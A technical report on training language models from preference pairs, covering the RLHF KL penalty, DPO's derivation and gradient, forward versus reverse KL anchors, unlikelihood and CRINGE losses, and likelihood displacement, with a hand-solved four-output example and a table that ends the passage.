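# Supervised preference optimisation anchored to a reference model

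## Preference data, the KL penalty and DPO

Supervised preference optimisation anchored to a reference model is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements about which responses are better. A typical training example holds a prompt, a better response and a worse one. The methods raise the probability of the better response, lower that of the worse one, and keep the rest of the model's behaviour close to that of a frozen earlier copy. They do this by gradient descent on a loss function, as in ordinary supervised learning. They belong to post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. They grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the origins of RLHF to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

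### The probability of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or chunks of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Repeating that step produces a whole response one token at a time, as Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of a course on the subject, explains. The probability of a response is therefore a product, and its logarithm a sum. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

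$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),\qquad \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$ and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. The literature borrows a word from reinforcement learning and calls $\pi_\theta$, the model under training, the *policy*.

If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the answer's probability is their product, 0.09. For two hundred tokens at 0.9 each, the product is less than one in a billion, so researchers nearly always work with logarithms. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so lowering the probability of one response raises the total probability of the others. As a probability approaches zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity.

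Supervised fine-tuning takes prompts with good answers and maximises the average log-probability of those answers, $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$. The log-probability is a sum over tokens, so each training step raises the probability of every token in the answer, given the tokens before it, and the model learns to imitate the answers. The objective does not directly mark any response as bad. It lowers the probability of other responses only because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one.

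A preference pair adds that missing information. An annotator, either a person or another model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The dataset consists of triplets $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred ("winning") response and $y_l$ the dispreferred ("losing") one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. In one experiment, they sampled four completions for each of 25,000 openings of film reviews and ranked them with a sentiment classifier, which gave six pairs per opening. In another, they used a public set of 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic, each ending in two model responses and a label for the one that a person preferred.

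### Reward, penalty and optimum

RLHF uses the pairs in two stages. It first fits a reward model, a network that gives each response a single score $r(x,y)$. Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma(\Delta r),\qquad \Delta r=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

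If two responses have equal scores, the annotator is equally likely to pick either. The annotator picks the higher-scoring response 73% of the time when it leads by one point, and 95% of the time when it leads by three. Training the reward model means minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding an amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. The model simplifies real preferences. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) notes that they can be cyclic (A over B, B over C, C over A), and that annotators differ in ways a single score cannot represent.

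The second stage trains the policy against the scores:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which the policy also starts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. If $\beta$ were zero, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response to each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model is accurate only on responses like those in its training data, so a policy that moves away from them can get high scores for poor text. This is one cause of over-optimisation,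 in which the training objective keeps improving while true quality falls. Second, the penalty preserves variety in the responses.

The best policy for this objective has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives each response its reference probability times the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. To prove that $\pi^*$ is optimal, we solve the formula for the reward, $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z$, and substitute it into the objective for one prompt, which gives $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when the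 policy equals $\pi^*$.

Under the formula, a one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's odds against another by about 2.7 when $\beta=1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta=0.1$. A response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, whatever its reward.

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is too many to enumerate, so the optimum can't be computed directly from the formula. RLHF approaches it by reinforcement learning, most often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO shifts probability towards those that scored well. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists three drawbacks: a separately trained reward model, an extra "critic" network that estimates expected reward, and a training phase prone to instability.

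### Two directions of KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the methods in this family differ in which direction they use. The one in the RLHF objective is the *reverse KL*,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big],$$

and swapping the arguments gives the *forward KL*,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

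The subscript on each expectation shows which model the samples must come from. Estimating the reverse KL directly requires samples from the policy, which changes at every step, so one has to keep generating new ones. The forward KL requires samples from the reference model, which never changes, so one can draw them once and store them. Its first term, $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, does not depend on $\theta$, so minimising the forward KL is the same as maximising $\log\pi_\theta$ on the reference model's outputs. This is supervised fine-tuning with the reference model as the teacher.

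The two directions also penalise different changes. Suppose the reference model gives some kind of response a probability of 10% and the policy has cut it to 0.01%, with all other responses scaled up proportionally. The forward KL is then about 0.60 and grows without limit as the policy's probability approaches zero. The reverse KL is about 0.10 and stays below 0.11 even when that probability reaches zero. If instead the policy gives 10% to something the reference model gives 0.01%, the two values swap. Forward KL therefore mainly penalises forgetting what the reference model does, while reverse KL mainly penalises taking up what it would hardly ever do. This difference matters for a method that lowers probabilities on purpose, and it is easy to miss when authors write only "a KL term".

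### DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The derivation runs the closed-form optimum backwards. Any policy $\pi_\theta$ is the optimum for *some* reward, namely

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt matters there, so the intractable $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. What is left of the reward model's training loss is a loss on the policy itself:

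$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\rho_\theta)\big],\qquad \rho_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The quantity $\rho_\theta$ measures how much larger the log-probability margin of the preferred response over the dispreferred one is under the policy than under the reference model. Computing it takes four log-probabilities per pair, two from the policy and two from the frozen reference model, and requires no text generation during training.

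The gradient shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta\rho_\theta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

A descent step pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the dispreferred response down, with equal force, and scales both by the weight $\sigma(-\beta\rho_\theta)$. At the start the policy equals the reference model and every pair has weight one half. Pairs that the policy orders wrongly, relative to the reference model, get more; pairs that it already separates well get less. The fading is slow. At $\beta=0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the weight drops below 0.05 only when $\rho_\theta$ reaches about 30, which means that the odds between the two responses have shifted by a factor of some ten trillion. (Spread over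 a couple of hundred tokens, that is less outlandish than it sounds.)

The reference model affects this gradient only through the weight, so it can shrink the update for a pair but never reverse it. When annotators disagree about a pair, the opposing labels balance at a finite $\rho_\theta$, but when they all agree, the loss keeps falling however large $\rho_\theta$ becomes. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that this is a known weakness and that DPO, without the regularisation a separately fitted reward model provides, can drift towards policies that put nearly all their probability on one response.

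DPO also leaves the absolute level of the two probabilities open. If the log-probability of the preferred response rises by 15 and that of the dispreferred one falls by 15, $\rho_\theta=30$. If the preferred one falls by 10 and the dispreferred one by 40, $\rho_\theta$ is still 30 and the loss is the same. DPO therefore permits likelihood displacement, a drop in the probability of the response that the annotators preferred. Its best-known relatives share this property. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO, identity preference optimisation (IPO) and the ranking part of sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) all have the form $\mathbb{E}[f(\beta\rho_\theta)]$, where $f$ is a logistic curve for DPO, a squared error around a fixed target for IPO, and a hinge that goes flat past a margin for SLiC. The choice of $f$ determines how far apart training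 drives the two log-probabilities, but not their absolute level.

DPO has the same optimum as RLHF with its KL penalty, but this equivalence concerns the global minimum. Tang and colleagues prove it for the whole class of losses, and then find that the regularisation these losses apply on a fixed dataset generally differs from RLHF's KL penalty. This is expected, because the KL penalty is an average over everything the policy might produce, while $\rho_\theta$ involves two responses per prompt.

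DPO worked well in its first tests, which Rafailov and colleagues ran in 2023 on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO had a win rate of about 61% against human-written summaries, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. When human raters compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The dialogue comparison was weaker because it used best-of-128 sampling as a substitute for PPO. Rafailov and colleagues had tried an existing PPO model from another source, but found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat Pythia-2.8B, the pre-trained model from which they had built their DPO policy.

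### The three-part loss

DPO is a supervised method. Its inventors call it "RL-free", and Tang and colleagues describe the whole class of such methods as replacing RLHF with a supervised learning problem. Avoiding reinforcement learning therefore does not set any later method apart from DPO. The methods examined here differ from DPO by handling the absolute probabilities of the preferred response, the dispreferred response and the rest of the distribution separately, whereas DPO uses a single difference between the two responses.

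As a baseline in the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained a model simply to maximise $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and minimise $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. Like DPO, this raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, but it omits the weight that depends on the reference model. The baseline was usable on the film reviews, but on the Reddit posts it produced summaries that began with a few sensible words and then repeated "when" dozens of times. Rafailov and colleagues attributed this to unconstrained minimisation of likelihood and left the baseline out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons.

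An early partial remedy came from SLiC-HF, the version of SLiC for human feedback. As Liu and colleagues set it out, its ranking loss comes with an added term that raises the log-probability of a good response, taken either from the fine-tuning data or from the best-ranked samples of the fine-tuned model. A general form with all the parts separate is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\underbrace{-\,a\,\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]}_{\text{maximum-likelihood term}}\;+\;\underbrace{b\,\mathbb{E}_{y_l}\big[h\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\big]}_{\text{push-down term}}\;+\;\underbrace{c\,A(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}_{\text{anchor}},$$

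with non-negative weights $a$, $b$ and $c$, an increasing function $h$, and some measure $A$ of distance from the reference model. The cleanest instance comes from Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, who take $h$ to be the identity and $A$ to be the forward KL. In their experiments the anchor is unnecessary when the data hold only accepted responses and indispensable when the policy learns from rejected ones. Other methods merge two of the terms or bring one in by a side door, but the same design decisions come up each time.

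The most delicate choice is how hard to push down dispreferred responses. With $h$ as the identity, the push on a response does not weaken as the response becomes rare, so the loss can keep improving forever by lowering the probability of text that the policy already never produces. Preventing this requires a fading weight like DPO's, a function $h$ that levels off, or an anchor strong enough to balance the push. Abdolmaleki and colleagues advise setting the anchor's weight just high enough that training removes the dispreferred responses from the reference distribution and leaves the preferred ones in place.

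A KL term over whole responses covers everything the reference model might produce, including its bad answers, so it partly counteracts the push-down term. The anchor can instead cover less, such as only the combined probability of the two responses in a pair, or it can apply token by token. A narrow anchor interferes less with learning but leaves more of the distribution unconstrained.

The last decision is whether to train on offline or on-policy data. Offline data, collected before training, are easy to obtain and reusable, but Calandriello and colleagues warn that a policy can reach a low loss on them while favouring responses that the dataset never covers. On-policy data, sampled from the current policy during training, show what the policy does but require constant generation and new labels. The theory for the offline case assumes that the responses came from the reference model, whereas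 public preference datasets often contain text from some other model. Rafailov and colleagues reduce this mismatch, but don't eliminate it, by first fine-tuning on the preferred responses and using the result as the reference model.

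## How the three terms move probability: a worked example

The three weights in the general loss are easier to judge on a case small enough to solve by hand. Suppose a prompt has only four possible outputs, which can be whole responses or candidates for the next token. W is the preferred output, L is the dispreferred one, and A and B are two others that no annotator has looked at. The reference model gives W a probability of 0.2, L 0.4, A 0.3 and B 0.1. The example and its arithmetic are original to this report.

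With the forward KL as the anchor, which is the choice of Abdolmaleki and colleagues, training maximises

$$J(p)=a\log p_W-b\log p_L+\beta\sum_i r_i\log p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the policy's probability for output $i$ and $r_i$ the reference model's. The last sum equals $-\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)$ plus a constant. Its weight $\beta$ is the $c$ of the general form and has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in the DPO loss.

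### Solving for the optimum

Every term is a number times a logarithm, so each output has a single coefficient:

$$k_W=a+\beta r_W,\qquad k_L=\beta r_L-b,\qquad k_A=\beta r_A,\qquad k_B=\beta r_B .$$

The probabilities must sum to one. At a maximum under that constraint, the ratio $k_i/p_i$ has to be the same for all four outputs, since otherwise shifting a little probability from one to another would raise $J$. Hence

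$$p_i=\frac{k_i}{K},\qquad K=k_W+k_L+k_A+k_B=a-b+\beta .$$

If all four coefficients are positive, this is the only maximum, because $J$ then equals a constant minus $K$ times the forward KL from the distribution $k_i/K$ to the policy. The three terms together then amount to supervised fine-tuning towards an edited copy of the reference distribution.

With $a=b=0.5$ and $\beta=2$, the coefficients are 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, which sum to 2, so the optimum is 0.45, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.10. A quarter of the total probability has moved from L to W, and A and B are unchanged. Whenever $a=b$, $K=\beta$, so dividing the coefficients of A and B by $\beta$ gives their reference values, and A and B stay unchanged. The amount moved from L to W is then $a/\beta$, so doubling $\beta$ halves it.

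| Objective, with β = 2 | W | L | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| a = 0.5, b = 0 (no push-down) | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| a = 0.8, b = 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| a = 0, b = 0.5 (push-down only) | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5, bounded push-down | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

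Without the push-down term, L falls only because W takes probability from everything else in proportion. A and B lose a fifth of their probability, exactly as L does, and the policy still produces L almost as often as W. With $a=0.8$ and $b=0.2$, W ends up slightly higher than in the balanced case, but L keeps 0.23 and the two unlabelled outputs pay for much of the gain. In general an unlabelled output ends at its reference probability times $\beta/(\beta+a-b)$, so it shrinks when $a$ is larger than $b$ and grows when $b$ is larger than $a$. The push-down-only row shows the second case. L loses 0.20, and the other three share it in proportion to their reference probabilities, so the largest part goes to A, about which nobody has expressed an opinion. (The last row uses a different push-down term, explained below.)

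There is still an argument for keeping $b$ below $a$. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) discusses a method by Arnal and colleagues that trains on rewards and shifts the baseline, the number subtracted from every reward. The shift gives high-reward samples more weight and weakens the push on low-reward ones, because failures sampled from another model aren't particularly worth learning from. Offline preference data often come from another model.

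### When the push-down term has no floor

The formula for the optimum works only if L's coefficient is positive, which requires

$$\beta\, r_L> b .$$

With $b=0.5$ and $r_L=0.4$, that means $\beta$ above 1.25. At exactly 1.25, the objective keeps rising as the probabilities approach 0.6, 0, 0.3 and 0.1, but they never reach those values. Below 1.25 there is no optimum. At $\beta=1$, for instance, L's coefficient is $-0.1$, so every tenfold cut in L's probability eventually adds another 0.23 to the objective, without limit. Just above the threshold, an optimum exists but is sensitive to $\beta$. At $\beta=1.3$, L keeps a probability of 1.5%, and a slightly smaller $\beta$ would send it to zero.

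For each candidate token, a network outputs a raw score, the logit $z_i$, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The derivative of $J$ with respect to $z_L$ includes $-b(1-p_L)$ from the push-down term and $\beta(r_L-p_L)$ from the anchor. As $p_L$ approaches zero, the first tends to $-b$ and the second to $\beta r_L$, so training keeps lowering $z_L$ if $b$ is larger than $\beta r_L$ and raises it if $b$ is smaller.

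*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same failure in reinforcement learning. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, samples a response and changes its log-probability in proportion to its reward. Applied to stored samples with rewards of $+1$ and $-1$, it maximises the log-probability of the good ones minus that of the bad ones. The negated log-probability of the bad ones has no upper bound, and the paper warns that the logits then head for minus infinity and the model's output eventually degenerates. This does not happen with fresh samples from the policy, because a response that has become improbable is rarely sampled again, so on average the push on it is multiplied by $p_L$.

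Le Roux and colleagues also give a reason to distrust the anchor as a cure. They prove that subtracting a baseline $c$ from every reward adds $-c\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$ to the loss, where $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the samples and $\pi$ is the policy. A negative baseline is therefore a forward-KL anchor. With $c=-0.6$, rewards of $+1$ and $-1$ become $1.6$ and $-0.4$, so the anchor stabilises training by giving less weight to the bad samples. They conclude that KL regularisation, baselines and early stopping all work by partly or fully ignoring negative examples, which limits what a policy can learn from stored data.

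The four-output example partly supports them. At $\beta=2$, L's coefficient is $+0.3$, so the full objective still trains the policy to imitate L, but with a weight of 0.3 instead of the 0.8 that plain imitation of the reference model would use. L's probability still falls from 0.40 to 0.15, and a smaller $\beta$ would lower it further. This limit matters mainly to someone who wants to eliminate L, because that requires working at the edge of the stable range.

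Their own algorithm, TOPR, imitates good samples at full strength and multiplies the push on bad ones by $\pi/\mu$, capped at one, so the push fades as the response gets rarer than it was in the data. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. As the trained model moved further from the one that had generated the data, plain REINFORCE lost much of its accuracy and PPO stopped improving. DPO did better than both but fell well short of TOPR, which used no KL penalty. It is less clear that the worse response in a preference pair should be treated the same way, because it may be a decent answer, unlike a wrong maths solution.

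### Why a reverse-KL anchor cannot hold it

Suppose we put RLHF's reverse KL into the example in place of the forward one:

$$a\log p_W-b\log p_L-\beta\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{r_i}.$$

No value of $\beta$ gives this objective a maximum. L's contribution to the divergence, $p_L\log(p_L/r_L)$, goes to zero as $p_L$ does. If the policy drops L entirely and keeps the other three in proportion, the whole divergence is only $\log(1/0.6)\approx0.51$. Each tenfold cut in $p_L$ raises the rest of the objective by $b\log 10\approx1.15$. At $\beta=2$ the penalty for losing L is at most 1.02 along this path, so the first tenfold cut more than offsets it. At $\beta=100$ it takes 45 such cuts, after which the objective keeps rising.

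The force on L's score shows the same thing. The reverse-KL anchor contributes $\beta p_L\big(\log(r_L/p_L)+\mathrm{KL}\big)$. At $\beta=2$ and $p_L=0.0001$, that is about 0.002, against a push of 0.5. The forward-KL anchor would contribute 0.8. Estimating the reverse KL from the policy's own samples would not reveal the problem, because those samples would almost never contain L.

A run with a reverse-KL anchor can still look stable, because a large enough $\beta$ creates a local maximum that gradient training can reach from the reference model. At $\beta=5$ with $a=b=0.5$, this maximum lies at probabilities of about 0.29, 0.29, 0.31 and 0.10, and training may well settle there. But if noise or too large a step takes L below roughly 3.6%, the push outweighs the anchor and L falls to zero. At $\beta=2$ there is no local maximum.

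A reverse-KL anchor works in RLHF because the reward is also averaged over the policy's own samples. A low reward for L therefore pushes $p_L$ down with a strength proportional to $p_L$. The anchor's opposing push is also proportional to $p_L$, but it includes the logarithm $\log(r_L/p_L)$, which grows as $p_L$ falls, so the anchor's push eventually becomes stronger. The choice of KL direction thus depends on the data. A reverse-KL anchor is enough when the loss pushes down only the policy's current samples, but a loss that lowers the log-probability of stored responses needs a forward-KL anchor or some other way to limit the decrease.

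### Push-down terms that fade: unlikelihood and CRINGE

One such brake is a different push-down term. Replace $-b\log p_L$ in the objective with $+b\log(1-p_L)$, or equivalently add $-\log(1-p_L)$ to the loss. As $p_L$ approaches zero this loss approaches zero as well, so there is nothing further to gain. Its force on L's score is $-b\,p_L$: strong while L is common, negligible once L is rare. With the forward-KL anchor the optimum has

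$$p_L=\frac{\beta r_L}{a+b+\beta},$$

which is above zero for every positive $\beta$. At $\beta=0.5$, where the logarithmic version has no optimum, this one gives 0.65, 0.13, 0.16 and 0.05. The drawback is a weaker effect. At $\beta=2$ it leaves L at 0.27, compared with 0.15. Getting L down to 1% with $a=0.5$ would take a $b$ of about 77, where the logarithmic push-down needs 0.78.

This loss is older than DPO. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to reduce repetition. Language models of the time fell into loops when they always picked the most probable next token, and one example in the paper repeats "Portuguese" until the text runs out. The method treats every token already in the context, except the correct next one, as a negative candidate, and adds $-\log(1-p)$ for each to the usual training loss. In the baseline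 model, a Transformer trained on Wikipedia articles, 44% of the four-word sequences in a continuation were duplicates, against 0.6% in human text. Unlikelihood training cut the figure to 28%. A further 1,500 updates, which penalised repeated phrases in the model's own continuations, cut it to 6%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. The method used no reference model, but continued training on real text partly served as an anchor.

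They also worked out that, with equal weights on the two terms, the loss pushes every unlabelled token down when the negative candidate's probability is below one half and up when it is above. The loss thus moves probability off the negative candidate without specifying where it should go. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) criticises token-level unlikelihood for this, because it can raise the probability of irrelevant tokens.

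Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, responded by naming a destination. For each token of a bad response, they sample an alternative from the $k$ tokens that the model currently ranks highest, leaving out the bad one, and add

$$\log\big(1+e^{\,z_{L}-z_{+}}\big)$$

to the loss, where $z_+$ is the alternative's score. The term pulls L down and the alternative up with equal force, $p_L/(p_L+p_+)$, which fades as L becomes rarer than its rival. In the four-output example with $k=3$, the alternative would at first be A half the time, W a third of the time and B a sixth. The model's own ranking, not the annotator's label, decides where the probability goes. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that this presupposes a model good enough to offer sensible candidates.

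They tested the CRINGE loss on a 400-million-parameter chat model given toxic prompts. A classifier judged 59.4% of the original model's replies safe, compared with 86.7% after unlikelihood training and 94.5% after one round of CRINGE. A second round, in which the model also trained on its own replies, labelled by the same classifier, raised this to 99.9%. That last figure is inflated because the classifier that judged the results had also labelled the training replies, but a separate toxicity tool confirmed the trend. On open-domain dialogue, CRINGE scored only slightly higher than unlikelihood training for overlap with human answers (17.8 against 17.5).

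*Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) moved from good and bad examples to preference pairs. It multiplies the loss for each pair by a sigmoid that approaches zero when the preferred response has become sufficiently more probable than the dispreferred one. This resembles DPO's fading weight, but the margin involves no reference model. Xu, Lee and colleagues also left out a KL term because they saw no degradation without one. They fine-tuned Llama 7B and tested it on AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following benchmark on which another language model picks the better of two answers. After one round of training, their method won 52.0% of comparisons with OpenAI's Davinci-003, and DPO won 50.2%. After a second round on new, automatically labelled responses, the figures were 54.7% and 53.6%. PPO won 48.5%. These models are small and old by now, but the results suggest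 that a fading push together with a maximum-likelihood term can work without an explicit anchor, at least over a short run.

### From four outputs to whole responses

The example gave L a reference probability of 0.4. For a whole response of two hundred tokens at 0.9 each, the condition $\beta r_L>b$ would call for a $\beta$ of about 700 million, and since the amount of probability moved is $a/\beta$, such an anchor would freeze the policy. The unlikelihood term fails the other way. Its force is proportional to $p_L$, so on a whole response it does next to nothing. (Averaged over many rejected responses drawn from the reference model, the condition relaxes to $\beta$ exceeding $b$ divided by the share of responses that annotators reject, because the push on any one of them is then spread as thinly as the anchor.)

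Anchoring token by token makes the condition far easier to meet. The KL divergence between two distributions over responses splits into one part per position. For a two-token response, it is the divergence at the first token plus the average divergence at the second, taken over first tokens drawn from the reference model. That average quickly becomes intractable as responses get longer, so Abdolmaleki and colleagues take one sampled response and compute the divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position. Each position in the sample then counts in full, instead of being scaled down by the tiny probability of reaching it. If the sample is the rejected response, the four-output calculation applies at every step, with $r_L$ now the probability of a single token. A token with probability 0.9 requires $\beta$ above 0.56, and one with probability 0.4 requires $\beta$ above 1.25. An anchor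 computed only along other responses does not protect the later tokens of the rejected one in this way. Abdolmaleki and colleagues list the need for a good estimate of the KL term as a limitation.

At the level of tokens, the rows of the table describe different positions in one pair of responses. The two responses compete directly only at the first token where they differ, because their contexts are different after that. From then on, only the maximum-likelihood term and the anchor act along the preferred response, as in the row with $b=0$, and only the push-down term and the anchor act along the rejected response.

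Most tokens in a rejected response did not cause its rejection, and the two push-down terms affect these tokens very differently. Suppose $b=0.5$, $\beta=2$, and the reference model gives a comma in a rejected response probability 0.98 and a less predictable token 0.3. Under the logarithmic push-down, the optimum is $(\beta r_L-b)/(\beta-b)$, so the comma barely changes, to about 0.97, while the other token drops to 0.07. Under unlikelihood, the optimum is $\beta r_L/(b+\beta)$, which is 0.78 for the comma and 0.24 for the other token. Unlikelihood therefore takes the most probability from the tokens the reference model rated most likely, which are usually punctuation and grammar.

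Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, had this problem when they used unlikelihood to steer maths models away from careless reasoning. As a token's probability approaches one, $-\log(1-p)$ goes to infinity, and they report that confident, trivial tokens destabilise training. They pass the loss through a sigmoid, which turns it into $1/(2-p)$. The force on the token's score is then greatest at $p=2/3$ and falls to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. They also penalise only tokens that become more probable when the model receives a prompt inviting mistakes, and they add a per-token anchor weighted by the reference probability. Across seven maths benchmarks, Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters gained 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 points on average. As written, their anchor applies to tokens sampled from the policy, so its average pull weakens on tokens the policy no longer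 produces, but this matters little when the push-down term is bounded.

Rare tokens remain a problem for the logarithmic version even with a per-token anchor. If the reference model gives a rejected token a probability of 0.01, a finite optimum requires $\beta$ above 50. Offline data written by another model contain many such tokens.

### Two distributions with the same DPO loss

In the four-output example, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of $p_W$ to $p_L$ relative to the same ratio in the reference model. At the optimum of 0.45, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.10, W is three times as probable as L. In the reference model it was half as probable, so the odds have grown sixfold and $\rho_\theta=\log 6\approx1.79$. A policy with 0.09, 0.03, 0.66 and 0.22 also makes W three times as probable as L, so $\rho_\theta$ is again $\log 6$ and the DPO loss is the same at every setting of its $\beta$. Yet this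 policy produces the preferred output less than half as often as the reference model did, and 88% of its output is A or B. By contrast, the three-part objective at $a=b=0.5$ and $\beta=2$ is $-2.47$ for the first policy and $-3.77$ for the second.

DPO training may be more likely to end at one of these two points than the other, even though their losses are equal. If each of the four scores could move independently, DPO would raise W's and lower L's by the same amount and leave the other two unchanged. Starting from the reference model, it would reach threefold odds with probabilities of about 0.47, 0.16, 0.28 and 0.09, close to the anchored optimum. A real network computes all its scores from shared parameters, so changing one response's score also changes others.

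In measurements, real networks behave more like the second policy. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogue preferences. DPO lowered the log-probability of the rejected responses by 26.35 and that of the preferred ones by 11.90. The margin between them therefore grew by 14.45, as minimising the loss requires. The log-probability of the model's most probable output rose by 5.85.

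## Falling likelihood under DPO and the added likelihood term

Several groups reported in 2024 that DPO made preferred responses less probable, and the same thing later happened on Pythia-410M. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

### From one token to whole responses

Earlier work had attributed the falling likelihood to limited model capacity, interactions among many training examples or tokens, or the fine-tuning that precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues designed an experiment with almost none of these complications. They fine-tuned three models for one epoch on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, which asked for a one-token verdict on a statement. They did this ten times for each pair of tokens. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged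 over the ten runs.

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens of different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none noted |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none noted |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none noted |
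| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
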